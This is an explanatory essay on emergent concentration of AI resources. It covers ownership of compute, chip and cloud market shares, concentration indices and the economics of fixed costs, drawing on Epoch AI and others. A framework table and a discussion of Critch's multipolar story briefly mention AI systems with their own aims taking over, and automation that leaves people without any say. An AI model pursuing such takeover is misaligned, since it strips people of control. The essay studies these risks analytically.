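# How AI resources concentrate in a few companies without anyone being in control

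## What it means for power to concentrate without a controller

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a long supply chain, from mines and chip factories to data centres and the companies that train models, and a few companies hold most of the market at several points along it. This can happen through emergent concentration, in which ownership, capital and computing power gather in a few hands through many separate decisions, none of them made to bring about that result. In a power grab, by contrast, a person or group deliberately tries to take power to which they have no right. Governments usually respond to a power grab by finding the people behind it and stopping them, but they can't do this with emergent concentration because nobody is directing it.

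AI resources can concentrate in a few companies through a series of ordinary decisions. A developer wants to train a model and needs compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run AI. Building a data centre would take years and more money than the developer has, so it rents chips from a large cloud company. The cloud company thinks the developer is promising and buys a stake in it, which brings a share of any profits and probably a loyal customer. An index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list in proportion to market value, already owns part of the cloud company. Once the developer sells shares to the public and joins the list, the fund buys those too. Then a ministry that needs an AI system for its staff compares the available products and picks the most capable one from a supplier that looks likely to survive.

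Anyone in that chain could defend their decision to a board or an auditor. But the decisions also reinforce one another. The ministry's payments let the developer rent more chips, and the rent pays for the cloud company's next data centre. When another developer goes looking for compute, the cloud company that the first developer's rent helped to build has the most to offer. After enough rounds, a few companies hold what everyone needs, though nobody chose that outcome. This happens only if size brings some advantage, so that developers and ministries keep choosing from the same few companies. With thirty cloud companies of equal size, the same decisions could leave the market well spread.

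There is evidence of these links. Fortune reported in February 2026 that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had signed a deal with the Pentagon. By late October, Fortune was reporting on the S-1 of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A US company files an S-1 before it offers shares to the public, so the filing is a step towards index funds being able to buy Anthropic's shares.

### Power and control

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition, describing power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Their wording is useful here because several companies that never speak to each other can favour the same outcome and get it, even though they have no common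 will.

Concentration is a state in which a few actors hold a large share of a resource or power. Centralisation is the process by which a resource becomes more concentrated, so a highly concentrated market may no longer be centralising. A controller is a person or organisation able to direct the other actors and answer for the joint result.

No one in the chain above fits that last description. The cloud company has power over the developer because it can raise its prices or refuse to renew the contract, but it cannot tell the ministry what to buy or the index fund what to hold. The fund can vote its shares in both companies, but it holds whatever stocks are on its index. The ministry can take its money elsewhere only to the extent that alternatives exist. So power can concentrate "without a controller" even when some participants have power over others and some benefit from the arrangement.

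It also falls well short of catastrophe. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, most people lose theirs as a result, and the arrangement becomes too entrenched for anyone to meaningfully contest. The chain of purchases meets at most the first of these conditions. Their definition does allow for cases without a plot, though. One of their examples is a developer that makes its systems widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of the market's structure.

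### The AI stack

People in the industry call the layers on which AI depends the AI stack. At the bottom, mining and refining companies supply the minerals. Above them, a small group of firms builds the machines that make chips; the best known is the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia designs chips and has others manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. Several of them rent out capacity as a cloud service. Their customers include frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models in existence. At the top, many firms build applications on models that others trained.

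Some companies operate at several layers. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents them out, trains frontier models and sells applications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claims a similar reach. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that he told the podcaster Raj Shamani that his company had the best technology chain, from chips through data centres to models. His claim is a sales pitch and poor evidence of rank, but it indicates that a developer would like to span the whole chain. A company that owns the layer below does not have to accept the terms of a single supplier there.

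### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. Because the formula squares the shares, large firms affect the score disproportionately. In an example from the US Department of Justice, four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent give a score of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600.

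Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than the index itself. If n firms are the same size, each holds 100/n percent of the market, and the index is n × (100/n)² = 10,000/n. For the market in the example, the result is about 3.8, slightly under the actual four because two of the firms are larger than the others.

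US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. Six equal firms would give an index of 1,667, and five would give 2,000. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The companies can try to rebut that presumption. Two merging firms with shares of a and b percent raise the index by 2ab, so a firm with 20 percent that buys one with 5 percent adds 200 points. The 1,800 threshold is a convention. The agencies adopted it in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. It has stayed there despite a change of government. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) kept the guidelines in force in February 2025, as the Washington Examiner's *FTC maintains Biden-era merger guidelines*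 (2025) reported, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still relies on them in its review of the third quarter of 2026.

The index has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, its merger test does not cover a company that gains its share by outselling rivals. Nvidia's share of AI chip sales, which Stead and Hobbs put at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026, contributes 6,889 points on its own, without a merger. Second, the index treats firms as independent. If five developers of equal size all rent from one cloud company and have the same funds among their shareholders, their market still scores 2,000, as it would if they had nothing in common.

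### How companies come to act alike

Independent companies can behave like one body by agreement, by imitation, or by responding separately to the same incentive. Only agreement needs a plan.

The familiar case is agreement, in which rivals talk, settle on a price or policy, and keep to it. Competition law exists largely to prevent this, though in the United States it is currently hard to tell collusion from permissible cooperation. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and only began collecting comments on a replacement in February 2026.

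Companies can imitate each other without talking. A cloud company might see a rival double its building programme, guess that the rival knows something about demand, and double its own. Companies that respond to the same incentive can act alike without even watching each other. If electricity is scarce, every data centre owner wants a faster connection to the grid, and legislators hear the same request from all of them.

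The founding of the frontier developers may be an example of this. Shamani asked Altman why so many people who helped start the current wave of AI had gone off on their own, mentioning Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Altman named nobody in his answer, but said that with stakes this high, many people trust only themselves to build the technology. In Infobae's rendering, each thinks the other's approach is bad and that he therefore cannot let power concentrate in the other's hands. This is one competitor's account of the others' motives, and they might give a different one. If it is roughly right, each founder was trying to prevent a concentration of power, and together they created several more customers for the same chips and the same cloud companies. This may well have reduced concentration among developers, but it did not reduce their dependence on those suppliers.

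Agreement, imitation and shared incentives are hard to tell apart from outside because they all produce similar prices and similar requests to government. Records of contact between rivals would point to agreement. A delay between the first company's move and everyone else's suggests imitation, and simultaneous moves after a common shock suggest a shared incentive, although a careful cartel could fake either pattern. The cause determines which remedies can work, because a ban on collusion does nothing about companies that have never colluded. The cause can also change. The Department of Justice warns that a merger in a highly concentrated market may increase coordination among the remaining competitors.

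### Emergent is not the same as gradual

Scenarios in which AI causes a large shift in power differ in whether people or AI systems end up holding that power, and in whether anyone sought it.

| | People hold the power | AI systems hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody sought it** | A faction uses AI to carry out a coup | AI systems with aims of their own take over |
| **It emerged** | A few owners end up with most of the compute and capital through ordinary trade | Companies and governments hand over decisions one by one until people no longer steer |

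The subject here is the lower left cell, but the line between emergence and power-seeking is not sharp. A company that grew large by selling a good product may then start to seek power by lobbying to keep newcomers out. The right column can also include cases where power moves without becoming concentrated, as it would if people lost power to a very large number of AI systems with different aims.

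Both emergent and deliberate concentrations of power can be fast or slow. An elected leader who dismantles the courts and the press over ten years acts slowly but deliberately. If companies race to release ever more persuasive AI, large numbers of people might lose their grip on what is true within a short time, although no company intended it. This second case is speculative, but it illustrates how emergent concentration could happen quickly. The speed determines how long everyone else has to react, even when there is no culprit because nobody intended the outcome. Emergent concentration is also not obviously milder, since a person shut out of the economy is no better off if nobody meant it to happen.

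### Structural risk and agent-agnostic processes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought into the AI policy debate the idea that harm can come from a situation more than from anyone in it. Analysts at the time sorted the risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories look at the last step in a causal chain, the person who abused the system or the system that failed. They proposed a structural perspective, which asks how technology changes the incentives under which people decide. Changing the behaviour of one malicious user or one careless engineer may considerably reduce the chance of misuse or an accident, but it barely changes the chance of harm in a structural case. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their examples include monopolistic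 markets, which could arise if AI brings increasing returns to scale and so favours big companies.

Structural pressures can contribute to what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

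Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, asked what keeps such processes going. *Robust* means that the process recovers from interference, and *agent-agnostic* means that it matters little who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The group also arrives even if different people take the lead. To keep one person from getting there, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to detach that person. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls this essentially the same idea as structural risk, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, made the link to markets explicit. Writing as tkgilbert, he advised examining roles and the market as a whole (whether it has monopolies, regulatory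 capture or unions) before considering what particular firms may do.

Critch's main illustration is a story, told in several versions, about companies that automate themselves until people have no say in the economy. In one version, software replaces managers first; in another, it replaces engineers first; in a third, the banks keep up by automating too. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure works as a control loop that rewards whichever company automates faster. Critch adds that this process is not itself an agent.

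The story is a thought experiment, and it leaves unclear at what point shareholders' interests stop being served if every company still works for its shareholders. One reply is that every board would like the others to slow down, but none can go first without putting its own company at a disadvantage, so the companies fail to reach a bargain. Whether or not that reply succeeds, ownership can concentrate without shareholders losing anything, and even while they do very well.

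A small case shows both the appeal and the limits of the idea that power can concentrate without a controller. Another frontier developer signed the Pentagon deal reported by Fortune just as Anthropic was designated a "supply chain risk". The supplier changed, but the Pentagon still bought from the same short list of companies. Yet the episode also shows that a government can shut out a supplier when it wants to, which gives it considerable power as a customer.

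*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Amodei as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that is happening "almost overnight, almost by accident". The headline omits both uses of "almost". Amodei also spoke of "a certain randomness" in how a few people end up leading these companies. That remark is about who leads, and it doesn't imply that the number of leaders is random too. A market may have room for only a handful of frontier developers even if luck plays a large part in which companies they are.

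### Three meanings of "concentrated AI"

AI concentration can refer to the development of models, the provision of AI services, or control over what AI systems do, so two people can disagree about whether AI is concentrated and both be right. These can vary separately. For example, a few developers might publish their models for hundreds of other firms to run, or a few providers might serve the whole world while each customer decides what to use the service for.

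Concentration is clearest in development, where a few companies train the most capable models. Large companies are also building the infrastructure, which suggests that provision is concentrated too, though the evidence is somewhat weaker. Control seems more diffuse, since very many users choose what to ask for and many firms adapt models to their own purposes. The most dramatic fears about AI involve a single will directing all AI systems at once. That would require concentrated control, which a few companies would not have just by owning the data centres.

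How reassuring this is depends on how secure the users' control is. A provider can raise its prices, forbid certain uses or withdraw a model, and Stead and Hobbs point out that an actor that controls indispensable infrastructure may be able to dictate terms and resist governance. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, give users more secure control. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies released their models this way, while OpenAI had released a couple and Anthropic none. But anyone who runs an open-weight model still depends on a supplier for chips.

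Altman raised control in this sense in August 2026. Wheatley quotes him as saying, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future." The much-repeated worry about "a handful of companies or people" is Wheatley's summary of the interview, not a quotation from Altman. Altman also said that fear of AI escaping human control could itself lead people to give up liberty for safety, which Wheatley took as a dig at Amodei. In November Altman was more direct. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him telling Shamani that one way for AI to go badly wrong is that "one person or company or country gets way too powerful relative to everybody else", and NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"* quotes his "dislike of too intense power concentration".

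His preferred safeguard is competition among several AI companies with different approaches. That would prevent a monopoly in development, and it would also suit a company that is already one of the competitors. But these companies could still rent computing power from the same few cloud companies, use chips from the same designer and want the same things from government.

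## How concentrated AI resources are, layer by layer

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. By the end of November 2026, Epoch had not added a later quarter to the series. It had left out early 2026 because the figures were not final.

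Epoch counts compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. To convert another chip, Epoch divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Two chips with the same rating may perform differently on real work.

Google owns more AI computing power than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it holds about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost four million of those (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) come from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

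### How Epoch works out who owns the chips

Few companies publish a list of their AI chips, so Epoch starts from what the chipmakers sold and works out who bought it. Epoch can easily assign Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because they make up most of the world's stock and Nvidia sells them to many companies.

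Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statement to investors that its five largest customers accounted for a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch divides that revenue among the five using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's spending on buildings and equipment. This comparison led Epoch to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from 11 percent to about 13 percent. If the share had stayed at 11 percent through 2025, Nvidia equipment would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget just as Meta was building heavily for AI, which Epoch found implausible.

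The next step is to convert revenue into a number of chips, allowing for the lower price that large buyers pay per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, they get 1.03 to 1.06 times as many, so the correction is small.

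Mistakes in the underlying counts can be much larger. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of Amazon's disclosures, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). In April, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Epoch AI had earlier written that the five companies controlled "about two-thirds" of compute, up from about 60 percent. Removing a million from a total of 21 million, with the five companies' holdings unchanged, raises their share from two-thirds to 70 percent. The correction, rather than growth in their share, therefore probably explains most of the gap between two-thirds and the newer figure.

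Several things are missing from the data or blurred in them:

- Epoch records a chip when its maker books the sale. The chip may then spend weeks or months with a server assembler or in a half-finished data centre. Nvidia's own stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, is not in the count.
- Some data centres have several owners. Epoch AI assigns each to the technology company involved, even where outside investors hold part of it.
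- Chip designs that Meta and Microsoft developed for their own use are absent from Epoch AI's list of tracked chips. Including them would raise the five companies' share.
- Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners for whom Epoch has no full breakdown. Many are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI.

Smuggling affects the Chinese share more than the American one. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Its median estimate for the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers have bought openly since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, so Epoch would have counted them under "Other" rather than under a hyperscaler. The wide range makes China's share uncertain but has little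 effect on the 71 percent figure.

### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and Epoch counts rented chips as the cloud company's. A ranking of chip owners therefore leaves both out, although they are two of the best-known companies in the field.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI was the easiest to estimate because it had disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch could work out the number of chips from their known power draw. Google was difficult to estimate because about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares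 the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Third parties estimated that Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025.

In September, Epoch followed this with estimates for each developer in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
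|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to say with confidence which had more. Epoch AI (2026) also acknowledges that the intervals involve some guesswork.

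The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million by then, which would give the five developers 31 percent, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five used 38 percent, while if it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running and the share is 51 percent. The claim that the five used less than half therefore depends on the shorter delay. That delay looks more likely because CoreWeave, the largest specialist cloud company, reported an installation time of about three months in early 2025 and was down to weeks by the end of the year.

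The rest of the compute goes to less prominent language-model developers, to companies running open-weight models, and to uses such as image generation, biology, robotics and the ranking of social media posts. This split could change quickly. Epoch considers a deliberately naive case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 40 percent in about two and a half years and roughly 80 percent within five. OpenAI's compute did grow about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, but two years of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and the two developers can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever.

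The use of computing power can also shift from one company to another without a change in ownership. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. This gave Anthropic the use of around 300,000 H100-equivalents without changing how much computing power SpaceXAI owned.

### From public to private supercomputers

Companies have replaced governments and universities as the main owners of the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. Companies' share of the total performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. Systems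 with mixed ownership make up the remainder.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, so adding one machine can noticeably change the result. The direction of the shift is still fairly reliable, because governments publish more about their computers than companies do. The missing systems are therefore probably private, which would make the real shift larger.

The public share of computing power collapsed even though governments kept buying research computers at their usual pace, because companies' systems grew faster. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for those of companies, a difference that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each. Colossus, which xAI had built by March 2025, contained about $7 billion of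 hardware.

Academic researchers can still rent cloud computing time, but this makes them customers of the companies whose systems they might want to examine. In discussing the shift, Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Besiroglu and colleagues that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023.

### From models down to minerals

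Most layers of the AI stack beneath compute are more concentrated than compute itself. In the August preprint *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for as many layers as he can. He finds low scores for models and cloud services and very high scores for physical inputs. The scores are only as reliable as the market shares used to calculate them, which come from very different sources.

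For models, Akimitsu used traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to models from many providers. On 20 July 2026 about a dozen providers shared the traffic, the largest had 19 percent, and the index was about 1,150. Akimitsu calls this figure a proxy, and it is weak evidence about the whole market because OpenRouter traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the platform's activity that month, which probably reflects who uses it.

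Cloud services score 1,410, based on estimates of companies' shares of 2025 revenue from the market research firm Synergy. The top three companies hold 63 percent. Revenue is a stand-in for installed computing power, and the market includes ordinary storage and hosting that has little to do with AI.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, scores 4,174. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply essentially all of it, and the largest of them has about 57 percent. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into a working unit, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it (90² = 8,100). Akimitsu squares only the shares of companies his sources name, so the score leaves out the other 10 percent, which would add at most 100 points. The memory and packaging shares are industry analysts' estimates, not audited counts.

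Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 because ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet scanners, the machines that print the finest circuits. With the market defined as those scanners, ASML's share is 100 percent and doesn't have to be estimated.

For minerals, Akimitsu measures concentration by country instead of by company. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which gives an index of 9,804. For cobalt, graphite, rare earths and copper, the index is higher for refining than for mining. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. Geology explains little of this. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material arrived, and each exit made sense on its own. For the countries that left, this looks like emergent concentration, but China's two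 decades of investment in refining may have been much more purposeful.

China has 99 percent of the gallium market, and its leverage comes from being able to refuse to sell, since raising the price would achieve little. Akimitsu defines an input's cost share as θ = px/C, where p is the input's price, x is the amount needed for one unit of the product, and C is the cost of that unit. A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by about a tenth of a percent. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

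Electricity can be scarce even though no firm dominates its sale. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, so a company may be unable to power a data centre.

### Counting developers or counting countries

Akimitsu concludes that the model layer is competitive among firms but dominated by two states, the United States and China. Using Epoch's database of frontier models, he finds a concentration index of about 490 for the organisations that released them in 2025, equivalent to some 20 developers of equal size. When he groups the developers by nationality, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

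Part of that contrast is arithmetic. Grouping developers by country raises the index just as a merger would, so the score by country is always at least as high as the score by firm. The rise over time is more informative, but the 2026 figure is weak because it rests on 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries gives exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index by 340 points. For 2025, the last full year, Akimitsu counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models out of 164. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, which is still far above the 2023 figure, so the consolidation seems real even without the 2026 number.

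The low score by firm may also understate concentration. It gives a small developer's release the same weight as OpenAI's best model, and it covers 164 models a year, more than most people mean when they talk about the frontier. Measured by compute used, five American developers may account for over a third of the AI compute running worldwide.

### How far to trust the index

Economists disagree about what a rise in concentration proves, and Akimitsu reviews the dispute. De Loecker and colleagues estimate that American firms' average markup over marginal cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent, and Philippon argues that competition declined as enforcement weakened. Shapiro objects that concentration isn't a reliable measure of market power, since an efficient firm can win customers in a market that remains competitive.

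Measured concentration depends heavily on how researchers define the market. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Both can happen because a national chain that opens a shop in a small town gains national market share while giving local shoppers another choice. Benkard and colleagues found that the median concentration index for narrow product markets fell between 1994 and 2019.

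Akimitsu responds that he defines each market by a step that buyers cannot work around. This is convincing for lithography, because a chipmaker that can't get an extreme-ultraviolet scanner has no rival machine to buy. It is much less convincing for cloud services, because a developer that needs 50,000 AI chips in one place can't use ordinary servers instead. He acknowledges that he used the broader definition for cloud services and that this lowers the concentration score. A narrower definition might put AI cloud services above the US agencies' threshold of 1,800, but nobody has published the market shares needed to check.

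The measured concentration of AI chips also depends on which chips are counted. Akimitsu reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent of them, close to the 83 percent by value that Stead and Hobbs give. But Google's TPUs make up about a fifth of the compute that Epoch tracks. Google has mostly kept them for its own data centres, so a count of chips sold to others includes few of them. If they are counted, Nvidia's share of the installed stock can't exceed about 80 percent. That share would still contribute up to 6,400 points to the concentration index, so the conclusion holds under either definition.

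The index can fall below the agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market even when a few companies own most of that market. Epoch's ownership figures show five companies holding 71 percent: Google has 25 percent, Meta a little over 10, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share about 35. A rough calculation puts the index between about 1,150 and 1,500, depending on how those three divide their share, which is still below the threshold. Both measures are correct, but neither shows whether a developer that falls out with one of the five could get what it needs from another.

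At the model layer, OpenAI rents its compute primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mostly from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies a company that competes with its own models. If Google used that position to deny Anthropic compute or worsen its terms, economists would call it foreclosure. An index of model usage would not show this risk. Developers can protect themselves by adding suppliers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. But most of the available suppliers are the same hyperscalers, and every supplier's leading chips depend on memory, packaging and lithography from a handful of firms.

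Even a company with most of a market may have little power over prices if new competitors can enter easily or its customers have bargaining power. Hyperscalers that design their own chips have some bargaining power over Nvidia, which is probably one reason they get a discount.

The claim that three companies control two thirds of the world's compute seems to confuse two statistics. Epoch's figure of "about two-thirds" was for five companies. The figures for three companies are shares of the cloud market. Akimitsu's table lists 63 percent for 2025, and Pilz and colleagues cite the research firm Gartner for Amazon, Microsoft and Google's 68 percent in 2019. Either could be the source of the claim, but neither measures AI chips. Meta owns a tenth of compute and the other four hyperscalers own about 61 percent, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon together own less than 61 percent.

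The table runs from the top of the stack to the bottom. Its scores for companies and for countries are not directly comparable.

| Layer | Leading holders | Share or index | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage (one platform) | About a dozen providers, the largest with 19% | HHI about 1,150 | July 2026 | Akimitsu |
| Model releases, by developer | No dominant firm | HHI about 490 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
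| Model releases, by country | United States and China | HHI 5,539, provisional | January–July 2026 | Akimitsu |
| AI compute, by user | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Probably under half | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, by owner | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71%; Google about 25% | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI supercomputers | Private companies | About 80%; public owners about 15% | Early 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
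| Cloud services | Three hyperscalers with 63% of revenue | HHI 1,410 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| AI chips | Nvidia | About 86%; no index | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HHI 4,174 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | HHI 8,100 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML, 100% | HHI 10,000 | July 2026 | Akimitsu |
| Gallium, by country | China, about 99% | HHI 9,804 | 2025 | Akimitsu |

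## Why high fixed costs and compounding returns leave few large owners

A company that develops a frontier model spends a great deal of money before the model has its first customer. This is a fixed cost, because it stays the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request, mostly for chips and electricity. If the fixed cost is high and the marginal cost is low, the average cost per request falls as requests increase. This economy of scale favours whichever company already has the most customers.

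Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and one cent per request to run. A developer that answers a billion requests has to charge 51 cents per request to break even, while one that answers 50 billion has to charge only two cents. Even with equally good engineers, the smaller developer couldn't match that price without losing money.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the costs of a foundation model (a large model that companies can adapt to many tasks) into three. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning the model adds a much smaller fixed cost for each field, such as health care. Running the model is the variable cost. A company that has paid for pre-training can therefore enter each new field quite cheaply, which is an economy of scope. The same model can copyedit text, check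 computer code and plan a holiday. A company that wants to sell only holiday planning has to pay for its own pre-training or use another company's model.

These advantages have limits. An AI developer has to own or rent more chips as it gains users, whereas a word processor's publisher pays almost nothing for an extra copy because it runs on the customer's machine. Fine-tuning also needs data that the developer often lacks. A manufacturer's records of its own machines and products may be the best material for adapting a model to its factories, which gives the manufacturer some bargaining power.

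### What models and data centres cost

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by Epoch AI, puts the cost of the most expensive training run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. These estimates spread the cost of hardware over its working life and count only each run's share, so a developer that had to buy the chips outright would need far more cash. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 percent of development costs to hardware, 29 to 49 percent to research staff and only 2 to 6 percent to energy.

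Final training runs account for a small part of a leading developer's research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 percent going to the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor that learns which experiments worked can skip many that didn't and get a similar result for a fraction of the cost. This makes the leader's fixed cost higher than a follower's, which weakens the leader's advantage.

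Total spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of the largest training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals presumably include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't all fixed costs.

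A data centre owner's costs are nearly all fixed. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Forty years of operating expenses would be less than the initial outlay, and the servers will need replacing long before then.

Few other companies could match what the largest owners spend. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For the full year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary servers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' spending at $97 billion in 2020 and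 $416 billion in 2025, with a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

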